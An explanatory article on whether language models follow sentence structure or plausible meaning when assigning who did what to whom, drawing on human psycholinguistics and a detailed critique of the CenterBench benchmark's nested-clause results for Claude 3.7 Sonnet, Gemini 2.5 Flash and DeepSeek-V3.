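# Do language models follow sentence structure or plausible meaning when they work out who did what to whom?

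## Sentence structure, plausibility and what human readers do

Most sentences describe an event, and readers have to work out who did what to whom. Linguists call whoever performs the action the agent and whoever it is done to the patient. In "The dog bit the man", the dog is the agent and the man is the patient. A reader can work this out by following the grammar, or by looking at the words and picking the most likely event. Both methods usually give the same answer, since dogs bite people far more often than people bite dogs, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which method the reader used.

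The same problem comes up with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. Suppose someone asks a model who chased the cat in the sentence "The cat that the dog chased meowed." If the model answers "the dog", it may have worked out the grammar, or it may just have learned from its training text that dogs chase cats. In "The cat that the mouse chased meowed", the grammar makes the mouse the chaser, even though cats usually chase mice. Researchers compare sentences like these to find out how much language models rely on structure and how much on plausible meaning.

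Word order is a helpful but unreliable guide to who did what to whom. English usually puts the agent first, as in "The dog bit the man". The passive sentence "The man was bitten by the dog" describes the same bite with the patient first, so a reader who always took the first noun as the agent would get it backwards. To get both right, the reader needs a parse, which is the grammatical structure assigned to a sentence and determines which noun goes with which verb. In the passive sentence, the main clues to that structure are the words "was" and "by". In the cat sentence, "that" opens a relative clause (a clause that describes a noun), and the cat is the patient of the chasing and the agent of the meowing.

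### Nested clauses and the plausibility gap

"The cat that the dog chased meowed" is a center-embedded sentence because one clause sits inside another and separates the outer subject, "the cat", from its verb, "meowed". Another relative clause can then describe the inner clause's noun, "the dog". Embedding depth is the number of clauses nested this way.

| Depth | Sentence | Events |
|---|---|---|
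| 1 | The cat that the dog chased meowed. | The dog chased the cat; the cat meowed. |
| 2 | The cat that the dog that the boy fed chased meowed. | The boy fed the dog; the dog chased the cat; the cat meowed. |
| 3 | The cat that the dog that the boy that the girl knew fed chased meowed. | The girl knew the boy; the boy fed the dog; the dog chased the cat; the cat meowed. |

The rule is that the last noun takes the first verb. The noun before it takes the second verb, and so on outward, until the first noun takes the last verb. Each verb except the last also has a patient, which is the noun just before its agent. At depth 3 the reader therefore has to store four nouns and then use them in reverse order, like plates coming off a stack. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, the paper that introduced the CenterBench test, write the general pattern for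 depth *n* as follows, where a noun and a verb with the same number belong together:

N₁ that N₂ that … Nₙ₊₁ Vₙ₊₁ … V₂ V₁

If the events are familiar, a reader can work out who did what without parsing the sentence. The main words of the depth-2 sentence, in alphabetical order, are boy, cat, chased, dog, fed and meowed. Most people could answer questions about the sentence from this list alone, because cats meow, dogs chase cats and boys feed dogs. A right answer about a plausible sentence (one whose event fits world knowledge) is therefore weak evidence that the reader parsed it. An implausible sentence is just as grammatical, but its event does not fit world knowledge, so the same guess gives the wrong answer. Someone who still answers correctly must have used the structure, or at least the word order.

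A question can show whether a reader relies on sentence structure or plausibility only if it asks about an unlikely event. In "The cat that the mouse chased meowed", the chasing is unlikely, but anyone can still guess that the cat meowed. Madhusudan and colleagues avoid this problem with sentences such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", where a reader relying on world knowledge would match both verbs to the wrong person.

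The plausibility gap is accuracy on plausible sentences minus accuracy on implausible ones, in percentage points. A model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly on plausible sentences and 65 percent on implausible ones has a gap of 15 points. The gap is negative if the model does better on implausible sentences. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because it can mean that a model parses every sentence correctly or that it does equally badly on both kinds, so the two accuracies matter as well as the difference.

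### How people cope with nested clauses

People have trouble understanding deeply nested sentences. In 1963, Noam Chomsky and George Miller discussed the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", which has depth 2 and leaves out the optional "that". The dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Hardt recounts in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* that they called the sentence "surely confusing and improbable" but held that it was perfectly grammatical and had one clear meaning. Chomsky explained this by distinguishing competence, a speaker's knowledge of the grammar, from performance, what the speaker manages to do with it. On this view, the limit on depth comes from short-term memory, not from English grammar.

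Edward Gibson's 1998 theory explains the demand on memory more exactly. A reader has to remember every sentence that has begun but not yet ended. Hardt illustrates this with "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy". At "driver", the reader is holding three unfinished sentences in memory, each still missing its verb. Gibson also drew on psychological findings about memory outside language, where people find it harder to retain items as more interfering ones arrive.

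In a 1995 rating study that Hardt describes, James Thomas found that sentences at depth 1 were easy to understand, but one more clause produced "near incomprehensibility". A later experiment by Gibson and Thomas suggests that readers lose part of the structure. They compared the grammatical sentence "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" with a version that lacked "admitted", which left the nurse without a verb. People rated the incomplete version as acceptable as the complete one. When Morten Christiansen presented such sentences without letting people reread them, they preferred the incomplete version. Readers who do not notice a missing verb can hardly have matched each noun to its verb. The illusion may depend on the language, since other researchers have argued that German speakers do not experience it.

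People also get almost no practice with such sentences. *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analysed 119 real examples of multiple center embedding from seven European languages, including English and Latin. The deepest in writing had depth 3, and in speech even depth 2 was practically absent. None of the examples had the pattern of the rat sentence, where each noun is the patient of the next clause. The depth-2 and depth-3 sentences in the table above also have this pattern. Karlsson took these results as evidence against the view that unlimited nesting is central to language in use. Because ordinary text contains almost no sentences of this form, a language model tested on them has had little chance to memorize them, but also little chance to learn how to read them.

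### Misread passives and "good-enough" comprehension

People sometimes misinterpret even short sentences with no nesting, such as "The dog was bitten by the man". Memory limits might explain why people fail on deeply nested sentences, but they are a less obvious explanation for these mistakes. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira documented such mistakes in three experiments in *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences* (2003). People listened to sentences and then named either the "do-er" or the "acted-on". Some sentences put the agent first, as actives do, and others, such as passives, put the patient first. Ferreira also varied whether the event was plausible.

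According to the summary in *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, by Cutter, Paterson and Filik, listeners were right about 96 percent of the time when the agent came first, whether or not the event was plausible. When the patient came first, they were right about 86 percent of the time for plausible sentences and 72 percent for implausible ones. The plausibility gap was therefore about 14 points for patient-first sentences and essentially zero for agent-first ones. Their errors were systematic, in that they reported the dog as the biter.

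Ferreira explained this with two shortcuts. One is to take the first noun as the agent and the second as the patient. The other is to choose the more plausible event. In an implausible active such as "The man bit the dog", the word-order shortcut gives the right answer and plausibility does little harm. In a plausible passive, word order misleads but plausibility helps. The implausible passive is the only case where both shortcuts lead to the same wrong answer, and people did worst on it. *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming* (Christianson, Luke and Ferreira, 2010) reports that Ferreira's modelling of the data needed both shortcuts and gave more weight to word order.

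This became a central piece of evidence for the "good-enough" account of comprehension. The account holds that people use quick shortcuts alongside a slower, more exact grammatical analysis, and sometimes settle for the shortcuts' result because it is good enough for their purpose. Grammar still has a role in this account. Ferreira's listeners were right almost three times out of four even on implausible passives, where shortcuts alone would have made them wrong nearly every time. Supporters also point to errors on garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a parse that the ending rules out. A rival explanation of such misreadings, noisy-channel inference, holds that readers weigh how likely each meaning is against the chance of an error in the wording.

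Christianson and colleagues repeated the test with 72 people and 24 of Ferreira's sentences, using yes-or-no questions. After "The angler was caught by the fish", for example, the screen showed "Catcher = fish?" Accuracy was 88 percent on plausible sentences and 79 percent on implausible ones. Plausibility made a difference only when the question was about the agent, and this time the effect was not reliably larger for passives than for actives. Participants also described a drawing after each sentence. People tend to reuse a structure they have just heard, and participants did produce more passives after plausible passives. But they also produced more after implausible actives such as "The fish caught the angler". The researchers interpret this as a sign that meaning and structure interacted. In their account, a listener who expects the angler to do the catching can keep the order of the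 nouns by treating the sentence as the passive "The fish was caught by the angler".

People seem to misinterpret passives more often when the wrong reading is more appealing. Chantavarin (2021), in *Examining The Competing Interpretations Hypothesis in the Comprehension of Noncanonical Structures*, ran a reading and a listening experiment with Ferreira's materials and had people rate how plausible each sentence would be with its roles reversed. When the reversed event was more plausible than the original, higher ratings went with more misinterpretations of the passive. The ratings made no difference for sentences like "The customer was thanked by the clerk", where either person might thank the other.

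Relative clauses like the one in the cat sentence also put the patient first, and there is some evidence that they have similar effects. *Time resolves syntactic-semantic conflict in temporary semantic illusions* deals with phrases such as "the waitress that the customer served". A brain response called the N400 is normally stronger when a word fits its context badly. At "served", it is no stronger for the implausible phrase than for its plausible counterpart, which suggests that the implausible phrase briefly seems fine to readers.

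### Do the errors happen during reading?

Markus Bader and Michael Meng challenged the good-enough account in 2018. They argued that people parse these sentences correctly and make mistakes only afterwards, when a question makes them search a fragile memory of the sentence for "the do-er". In their experiment, participants had to judge quickly whether a sentence was plausible. Anyone who misread "The dog was bitten by the man" as a dog biting a man should have called it plausible. Participants were highly accurate on all sentence types, including implausible sentences that put the patient first.

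Cutter and colleagues then tested the idea without asking about the roles. They gave 60 younger and 60 older adults sentences such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", followed by a sentence in which either the peasant or the king rode home. Readers who had swapped the roles would think the peasant was dead, so they should have slowed down when the peasant rode home. The reading times showed no sign of this, and readers seemed to interpret patient-first sentences the same way as agent-first ones. Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues (2019), in *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember*, found in four experiments that people read passives faster than actives, although they made more errors on passives when the questions targeted agent and patient. If readers first took the patient for the agent and then had to correct themselves, they should have read passives more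 slowly. This result is mainly evidence against the word-order shortcut and tells us less about plausibility.

Other evidence suggests that some errors arise during reading. Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky, in *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies*, recorded brain activity from 159 people reading German sentences such as one in which a surfer attacked a shark. The verb produced a larger P600, a response that researchers associate with reanalysis of a sentence, when readers went on to answer correctly, but not when they went on to give the plausible but wrong answer. This difference was present before the question appeared, which is hard to explain if all errors arise in answering it. Errors probably arise both in reading and in answering. The way people are asked clearly matters a great deal. Cutter and colleagues note that the disadvantage for patient-first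 sentences is large when people must name the agent or patient, small with ordinary comprehension questions, and absent when they judge plausibility.

Experimenters mostly test language models with comprehension questions. They give the model a sentence and a question such as "What did the cat do?", then score its answer against the one that follows from the grammar. They may also put solved examples before the question, called few-shot examples, or switch on a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

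## The CenterBench experiment: accuracy on nested clauses from depth 1 to depth 6

CenterBench contains 9,720 comprehension questions about 360 center-embedded sentences. Madhusudan and colleagues released it in October 2025 and published the accompanying paper in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. The benchmark has 60 sentences at each depth from 1 to 6, half of them plausible and half implausible. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues compared plausible and implausible sentences in 2019, but with only 28 pairs, all at one depth. With six depths, researchers can see whether plausibility matters more as the structure gets harder to follow.

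### How the researchers made the sentences

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, generated the plausible sentences. Most of their nouns are common words for animals, occupations and vehicles, which the researchers took from a published record of the words people give when asked to name, for example, a four-footed animal. The instructions to GPT-4 fixed the grammatical pattern for each depth and required realistic events that made sense in order, starting from the innermost clause, so that a dead animal could not go on to chase anything.

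The researchers then checked the sentences and repaired the faulty ones. "The cat that the dog that the boy caught chased meowed" failed because the dog would have had to chase the cat after being caught. They changed "chased" to "saw", since a caught dog can still see a cat.

The events stay simple even at depth 6. In one sentence, a child saw a dog, the dog barked at a cat, the cat chased a squirrel, the squirrel startled a bird, the bird pecked a worm, the worm nudged an apple, and the apple rolled. The sentence is hard because all seven nouns come first, in reverse order, and then all seven verbs follow in a row ("saw barked at chased startled pecked nudged rolled").

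The researchers created the implausible sentences with a procedure they call circular verb swapping. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, first listed typical verbs for each noun, some that take an object and some that do not. A program then chose one category (animals, people or vehicles), drew nouns from it at random and gave each noun a verb typical of the next noun in the sentence. It gave the last noun a verb typical of the first.

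One of the depth-4 sentences shows the result. The numbers match each noun with its verb:

The waiter₁ that the mailman₂ that the teacher₃ that the police officer₄ that the photographer₅ seated₅ photographed₄ read rights to₃ lectured to₂ delivered mail₁.

| Noun | Typical verb | Verb after the swap | Event in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiter | seated | delivered mail | The waiter delivered mail. |
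| mailman | delivered mail | lectured to | The mailman lectured to the waiter. |
| teacher | lectured to | read rights to | The teacher read rights to the mailman. |
| police officer | read rights to | photographed | The police officer photographed the teacher. |
| photographer | photographed | seated | The photographer seated the police officer. |

Each verb's usual agent appears elsewhere in the sentence as a tempting wrong answer. A reader relying on world knowledge would say that the police officer read someone their rights, but the verb's grammatical subject is the teacher. A model that always assigned each verb to its usual agent would score close to zero on questions about who did what. The swap guarantees only that another noun in the sentence fits the verb better, so some of the events are less odd than others. Photographers, for example, often seat people before taking a portrait.

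The two halves of the dataset share grammatical patterns but not vocabulary. Plausible sentences mix categories of nouns, as in the one about the child, the dog and the apple, and mostly use everyday verbs. Implausible ones stay within one category and often have long, rare verb phrases such as "lane-split past" and "blared the siren at". Madhusudan and colleagues considered using the same nouns in both halves and making cats bark and dogs meow in the implausible one, but decided against it because they could not find enough suitable verbs for chains of up to seven nouns. Part of any difference in accuracy between the halves could therefore come from the wording.

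### Six kinds of question

Because every sentence follows the same pattern, a program could work out the correct answers by pairing nouns and verbs in reverse order. It then filled in templates for six types of question. The total of 9,720 is what six questions for every noun would give, which means 12 questions about a depth-1 sentence and 42 about a depth-6 sentence. Applied to the waiter sentence, the templates produce questions like these:

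| Type | Group | Example question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action performed | Easy | What did the teacher do? | Read rights to the mailman |
| Agent identification | Easy | Who read rights to the mailman? | The teacher |
| Entity count | Medium | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 5 |
| Nested dependency | Medium | What did the entity that was photographed do? | Read rights to the mailman |
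| Causal sequence | Hard | What series of events led to the teacher's action? | The photographer seated the police officer; the police officer photographed the teacher |
| Chain consequence | Hard | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | The waiter delivered mail |

The two easy question types matter most for judging whether models follow structure or plausibility, because they ask directly who did what to whom. The researchers call them easy because each requires matching only one noun with one verb. The correct match still depends on the sentence's structure, and at depth 6 the model has to find it among seven nouns and seven verbs.

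The other four question types demand more. A nested-dependency question requires a model to find the person someone photographed and then what that person did. The hard questions also rely on the convention that one event in a nested sentence causes the next, which grammar alone does not establish. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", the cat may have meowed because of the chase, or an hour before it. A model could therefore parse the sentence perfectly and still give an answer that CenterBench counts as wrong.

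### The models and their age

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The accuracies below come from runs with reasoning mode off. Turning it on improved most results considerably. The prompt contained no solved examples and told the models to reply with only a short answer in words from the sentence, so they could not work through the structure in writing. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero.

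All three models are old by the standards of December 2026. DeepSeek moved its chat service to DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*), and Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 June 2025 (Google, *Gemini deprecations*). Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, the month before the EACL paper came out (Anthropic, *Model deprecations*), so researchers can no longer repeat that part of the experiment through Anthropic's own service. Testing newer Claude models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, would require a different setup because they do not accept a temperature of zero.

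No one appears to have published CenterBench results for models released in 2026. The accuracies come from models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025 that had to answer immediately, so they are a poor guide to how current models would score.

### Accuracy on the easy questions

The table gives the percentage of easy questions each model answered correctly, with the score for plausible sentences before the slash and the score for implausible ones after it.

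| Depth | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gap | DeepSeek-V3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 / 95.4 | 3.8 | 97.2 / 98.3 | −1.1 | 99.6 / 95.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 88.4 / 81.8 | 6.6 | 90.1 / 66.7 | 23.4 | 74.8 / 60.9 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 84.1 / 66.9 | 17.2 | 81.7 / 54.2 | 27.5 | 68.4 / 48.9 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 87.0 / 53.0 | 34.0 | 70.2 / 37.3 | 32.9 | 58.8 / 33.0 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 83.9 / 51.0 | 32.9 | 62.6 / 32.5 | 30.1 | 54.0 / 26.3 | 27.7 |
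| 6 | 80.9 / 43.0 | 37.9 | 54.6 / 32.7 | 21.9 | 45.6 / 20.1 | 25.5 |

At depth 1 the models made few mistakes of either kind. In one of the implausible sentences at this depth, "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", the elephant neighs and the horse trumpets. All three models correctly answered at least 95 percent of easy questions about such sentences. They could evidently follow a single relative clause, or at least its word order, even when a different reading was more plausible.

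The models' results diverged at depth 2, when a second nested clause was added. Gemini's accuracy on implausible sentences fell from 98.3 to 66.7 percent, while its accuracy on plausible ones was still 90.1 percent. DeepSeek lost accuracy on both kinds. Claude did best at depth 2 and showed a large gap between plausible and implausible sentences only from depth 3 onwards.

Between depth 3 and depth 6, Claude's accuracy fell by about 3 points on plausible sentences and about 24 points on implausible ones. At depth 6 it got more than half of the answers wrong on implausible sentences, so it is hard to argue that it handles six nested clauses fairly well. Researchers might have concluded that it does if they had tested only plausible sentences, which had the same nesting.

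Gemini's and DeepSeek's accuracy also fell on plausible sentences, to about half the answers right at depth 6. Plausibility evidently can't fully replace parsing, because many of the verbs in these sentences, such as "saw", "followed" and "chased", suit several of the nouns. Someone who knows only that a sentence contains a hawk, a snake, a lizard and the verb "followed" can't tell which animal followed which.

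Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences widens systematically with complexity. The table supports this up to depth 4. Averaged over the three models, the gap grows from about 2 points at depth 1 to 15, 21 and 31 points at depths 2, 3 and 4, then levels off at 30 points at depth 5 and 28 at depth 6. Only Claude's gap is widest at depth 6. Gemini's gap shrinks from 32.9 points at depth 4 to 21.9 at depth 6 because its accuracy on plausible sentences keeps falling while its accuracy on implausible ones settles at about a third.

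A narrowing gap between accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences at great depth doesn't show that a model has returned to following the structure. DeepSeek answered only 20.1 percent of easy questions about implausible depth-6 sentences correctly, and picking one of the other six nouns at random would answer an agent question correctly about 17 percent of the time. Accuracy this low has little room to fall, so the gap can shrink if accuracy on plausible sentences drops.

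The researchers interpret the widening gap as a shift from analyzing structure to relying on familiar associations between words, but there are other possible explanations. The gap on easy questions is too large to be due to chance. Each accuracy figure at depth 6 is based on 30 sentences and, with six questions per noun, 420 easy questions.

### Differences between the question types

The effect of plausibility depended heavily on the type of question. Averaged over the three models and six depths, the gap was 27.6 points for action questions and 15.1 points for agent questions. Madhusudan and colleagues treat both types as basic retrieval, in which familiar associations help a model find the answer.

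The gap may be smaller for agent questions because a model can answer them without matching verbs to their agents. In sentences of this pattern, whoever acted on the mailman is always the next noun after him, as in "the mailman that the teacher", so a model can answer "Who read rights to the mailman?" by finding the mailman and taking the next noun. To answer "What did the teacher do?", the model has to pick the right verb from the row at the end of the sentence, which also includes "lectured to". Action questions are therefore probably the better test of whether a model has matched nouns and verbs correctly.

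On counting questions the gap was 5.0 points. The researchers class counting as structural processing, where meaning helps less. But counting the participants doesn't require knowing who did what to whom, so confusion about agents and patients is unlikely to have caused even this small gap. The vocabulary may have caused it, because "delivered mail" and "read rights to" each contain an extra noun. A model that counted mail and rights as entities would answer seven instead of five for the waiter sentence. Plausible sentences can have the same problem. For "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case", CenterBench accepts the answer three, which leaves out the case.

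On nested-dependency questions, accuracy differed by only 1.8 points between plausible and implausible sentences. The researchers group these questions with counting as structural processing. The small gap is still surprising, because each question contains an action question. To say what the photographed person did, a model has to find the teacher and then the teacher's verb, and elsewhere plausibility made the most difference to finding the verb. Perhaps these questions were so hard that the models often failed on both kinds of sentence, leaving little room for a gap. The results by depth don't show whether this happened, because they combine nested-dependency and counting questions.

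Those combined results also follow no simple pattern. DeepSeek's accuracy on medium questions about implausible sentences fell from 71.7 percent at depth 1 to 19.5 percent at depth 3, then rose to 56.0 percent at depth 6. A model seems unlikely to parse six nested clauses better than three, so the recovery more likely has to do with the questions or how the model interpreted them.

#### The reversal on consequences

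On questions about consequences, by contrast, the models did better with implausible sentences at every depth, answering 20.4 percent correctly overall, compared with 14.8 percent for plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that familiar associations can reduce accuracy. In their account, models given a plausible sentence choose an outcome that seems natural instead of tracing the chain of events in the sentence.

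These accuracies are too low to support much of an explanation. The prompt required models to answer "none" when a noun's involvement had no further consequence, as is true of the first noun in every sentence. Each noun had one such question, so a model that always answered "none" would be right about half the time at depth 1 and one time in seven at depth 6. It would average about 27 percent over the six depths, which is better than the tested models did on either kind of sentence. The reversal may reflect how the models understood the word "consequence", or how often they answered "none", more than whether they followed the structure.

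Scores on the hard questions were also low when the sentences were easy to parse. At depth 1, Claude correctly answered 99.2 percent of the easy questions about plausible sentences but only 44.5 percent of the hard ones. It could clearly identify who had done what in most of these sentences, so nesting cannot be the main reason for its mistakes.

Across all the hard questions, the average gap was about 2 points in favour of plausible sentences. Questions about consequences pulled that average down, so the causal-sequence questions must have had a gap of roughly 9 points. The average is small because these two effects go in opposite directions and nearly cancel out.

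#### The headline figure

The paper's abstract reports median gaps of up to 26.8 points. That figure is Claude's median across all depths and question types. The corresponding medians are 22.6 points for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. Averages that give equal weight to each depth and to the easy, medium and hard groups are smaller, at about 8 points for Claude, 10 for Gemini and 9 for DeepSeek.

Claude has the largest gap by the first measure and the smallest by the second. This is probably because its scores range from very high to very low, and a median can move a long way when only a few scores near the middle change. The easy questions are better evidence of how plausibility affects answers about who did what to whom, which neither measure summarizes well. The average gap on those questions was about 22 points for Claude and Gemini and 19 for DeepSeek.

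### The human pilot

Madhusudan and colleagues also gave some of the sentences to 24 volunteers. This test stopped at depth 4 for practical reasons. It used one sentence for each combination of depth and plausibility, and each sentence received about 18 answers. On plausible sentences, the volunteers were right 83 percent of the time at depth 1, 67 percent at depth 2, 39 percent at depth 3 and 72 percent at depth 4.

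Plausibility had no consistent effect on people's accuracy. They did equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at depth 1, better on plausible ones at depths 2 and 4, and better on implausible ones at depth 3. The researchers contrast this with the models' growing gap between the two kinds of sentence, and suggest that people may switch strategies and pay closer attention to the grammar when they can't rely on meaning.

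The pilot is too small to support that contrast. The four accuracies on plausible sentences represent 15, 12, 7 and 13 correct answers out of 18, so a single answer changes an accuracy by almost 6 points. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error on the gap between two such accuracies would be roughly 30 points either way, about the size of the models' average gap at depth 4 (31 points). The pilot could easily have missed a human gap that large, or shown one by chance where none existed.

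The human test also used only one sentence per condition, a weakness that more volunteers would not fix. Accuracy rose from 39 percent at depth 3 to 72 percent at depth 4, perhaps because the depth-3 sentence happened to be confusing or the depth-4 sentence had words that were easy to match. That explanation is simpler than supposing that an extra clause made the sentence easier, which would go against decades of research on nested clauses, including James Thomas's finding that even depth 2 was nearly incomprehensible. The researchers avoided this problem when testing the models by using 30 sentences of each kind at every depth.

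Larger experiments, such as Ferreira's on passives, have found that plausibility does affect how people understand sentences. Those experiments didn't use deeply nested sentences, so they cannot show whether the gap grows with depth for people as it did for the models. Finding out would take an experiment that gives people many sentences at each depth and asks them the same questions the models answered.

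## What the CenterBench gap can and cannot show

Madhusudan and colleagues reason that a model relying only on structure should do equally well on plausible and implausible sentences, because the structure is the same in both. The models did worse on the implausible ones, so meaning must have influenced their answers. The researchers treat the size of the gap as a measure of that influence.

If the two halves of the dataset differ only in plausibility, a gap shows that meaning affects the answers. But the researchers say that models "abandon structural analysis" as sentences become more complex, which suggests the models could have followed the structure but didn't. A gap can appear, and widen, even in a model that follows the structure whenever it can.

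### Fallback and override

Suppose a model is given "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" and answers that the mailman delivered the mail. This may be a fallback, where the model failed to match the nouns with their verbs and relied on plausibility instead. Or it may be an override, where the model correctly matched the waiter with "delivered" but still answered "the mailman" because mailmen deliver mail. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but better parsing would prevent only the fallback.

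The models' near-perfect results at depth 1 suggest that plausibility seldom overrides an easy parse. It could still do so often in deeper sentences if a model gives plausibility more weight when its parse is less certain.

Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions do not test parsing directly, but argue that models that built grammatical structures should perform identically on sentences that differ only in plausibility. That standard is too strict, because a reader who parses most sentences will still show a gap if plausibility helps with the rest. Ferreira's listeners showed such a gap on patient-first sentences, even though they understood most of the implausible ones.

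### How fallback alone could widen the gap

A simple model of fallback, which is an illustration and not part of the CenterBench paper, makes this easier to see. Suppose a language model parses a sentence successfully with probability *s* and then always answers correctly. If the parse fails, it guesses from plausibility. The guess is right with probability *g* on plausible sentences and always wrong on implausible ones. This gives:

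- accuracy on plausible sentences = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*
- accuracy on implausible sentences = *s*
- plausibility gap = (1 − *s*)*g*

At depth 6, Claude answered 43.0 percent of easy questions about implausible sentences correctly, so *s* is 0.43 and the parse fails 57 percent of the time. The gap of 37.9 points then makes *g* about 0.66, which means that guessing from plausibility would produce the correct answer about two-thirds of the time when the parse of a plausible sentence fails.

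The table gives the same calculation for all three models. It leaves out depth 1, where they made too few mistakes for a useful estimate.

| Depth | Claude: parse fails (1 − *s*) | Claude: *g* | Gemini: parse fails (1 − *s*) | Gemini: *g* | DeepSeek: parse fails (1 − *s*) | DeepSeek: *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
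| 4 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

A widening gap need not mean a growing preference for meaning over structure. DeepSeek is the clearest case. Its gap rose from 13.9 points at depth 2 to 27.7 at depth 5, while *g* hardly changed. On this account, DeepSeek used plausibility in the same way throughout but fell back on it more often. Gemini's gap grew between depths 2 and 4 even though its guesses became less successful.

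Claude fits this explanation only partly. From depth 4 to depth 6, *g* stayed near 0.7 while *s* fell from 0.53 to 0.43, so more frequent parsing failures can account for the wider gap. But *g* doubled between depths 2 and 4, so more frequent failures can't fully explain the results there. Claude may have begun to rely more on plausibility, or the plausible sentences at depth 4 may have been easier to guess. Its accuracy on plausible sentences rose slightly from depth 3 to depth 4, which suggests that the particular sentences mattered.

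The model also counts every guess on an implausible sentence as wrong, though a random guess will sometimes be right. DeepSeek scored near chance at depth 6, so it may have parsed even fewer sentences than the table implies.

### Why accuracy cannot separate the two

Override alone could also produce the same accuracies. Suppose Claude parsed every depth-6 sentence correctly but ignored the parse 57 percent of the time and chose the plausible answer instead. If that answer was right two times out of three on plausible sentences, the accuracies would be the same.

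Psychologists face the same problem when they study bias. *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables* (Gutkin and Heck, 2025) discusses a task in which people see a Black or white face and then say whether a second picture shows a gun or a tool. One theory, which corresponds to fallback, holds that people try to identify the object and rely on a racial stereotype only if they fail. Another, which corresponds to override, holds that the stereotype comes first and people sometimes correct it. The two theories are algebraically identical, so they predict the same numbers of right and wrong answers, and counting those answers cannot distinguish them.

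The equation for plausible sentences is also standard in this research. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* applies it to a task in which people report what they themselves see while a computer-drawn figure may see something different. When the two views agree, the chance of a correct answer is *C* + *A*(1 − *C*), where *C* is the chance that deliberate control succeeds and *A* is the chance that the automatic response takes over if it doesn't. To estimate *C* and *A*, the researchers also use the proportion of wrong answers when the views differ, because they can treat those errors as automatic responses. On CenterBench, a wrong answer may be the plausible one or a random noun, and the published accuracies do not distinguish the two.

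Gutkin and Heck propose using response times to distinguish between the theories of bias. If people have to overcome a stereotype, correct answers that go against it should take longer. This test would not work well for a language model that answers immediately, because it does roughly the same computation for each word whether or not it first favoured another answer.

### The median gap of 26.8 points

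The paper's headline figure, a 26.8-point gap for Claude, has a different problem. Madhusudan and colleagues describe it as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of six depths and six question types. If it is, at least 18 of those gaps must be 26.8 points or larger.

The paper's own accuracies make it very unlikely that half of Claude's 36 gaps were at least 26.8 points. Claude's average gap was 22.1 points on easy questions but only about half a point on both medium and hard ones, which gives an overall average of 7.7 points. To produce that average, the other half of the gaps would have to average −11.5 points or lower, so Claude would have had to do far better on implausible sentences in many conditions. The gap did reverse on questions about consequences, but by an average of only 5.6 points across the three models.

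The 26.8 points are more likely the difference between two medians, one for Claude's accuracies on plausible sentences and one for its accuracies on implausible ones. A figure in the paper gives 26.8 points as Claude's gap and shows the spread of each model's accuracies on the two kinds of sentence, pooled across all depths and question types.

That calculation can give a very different answer from the median of the gaps. Suppose a model scores 90, 70 and 20 percent on three sets of plausible sentences, and 88, 40 and 18 percent on the matching implausible sets. The gaps are 2, 30 and 2 points, so the median gap is 2. But the median accuracy falls from 70 to 40 percent, a difference of 30 points. Claude's 26.8 points may therefore be calculated correctly but described wrongly, and may not be the size of a typical gap.

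### Wording that differs between the two halves

CenterBench's implausible sentences may be harder to parse than its plausible ones, because their long verb phrases make it harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins. The argument so far has assumed that the two kinds are equally easy to parse. One implausible depth-5 sentence introduces a lawyer, a photographer, a firefighter, a judge, a waiter and a police officer, in that order, and then ends "subpoenaed arrested took food orders from ruled against rescued photographed". Its six verbs take up ten words, and "took food orders from" contains an extra noun. In a plausible sentence of the same depth, the verbs are "snapped released saw followed ate died", one word each. A model could handle the nesting equally well in both sentences and still make more mistakes on the first, because it has to separate the verbs before matching them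 with the nouns.

Some implausible sentences also use verbs in ways that are barely grammatical. In one depth-3 sentence, a lion echolocates a skunk, although "echolocate" seldom takes an object. In another, a horse "basked toward" a starfish, and it isn't clear what event that describes, let alone how likely it is.

Madhusudan and colleagues respond to several objections about the materials, including that the implausible sentences also break up familiar word combinations, such as doctors and prescribing. They say this is intentional, because familiar combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. They cite a 1999 study by Maria Lapata and colleagues in which the best predictor of plausibility ratings was how often words occurred together. This is a good defence of replacing familiar nouns with unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't cover the length of the verbs or the difficulty of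 telling them apart, which have nothing to do with whether an event is likely.

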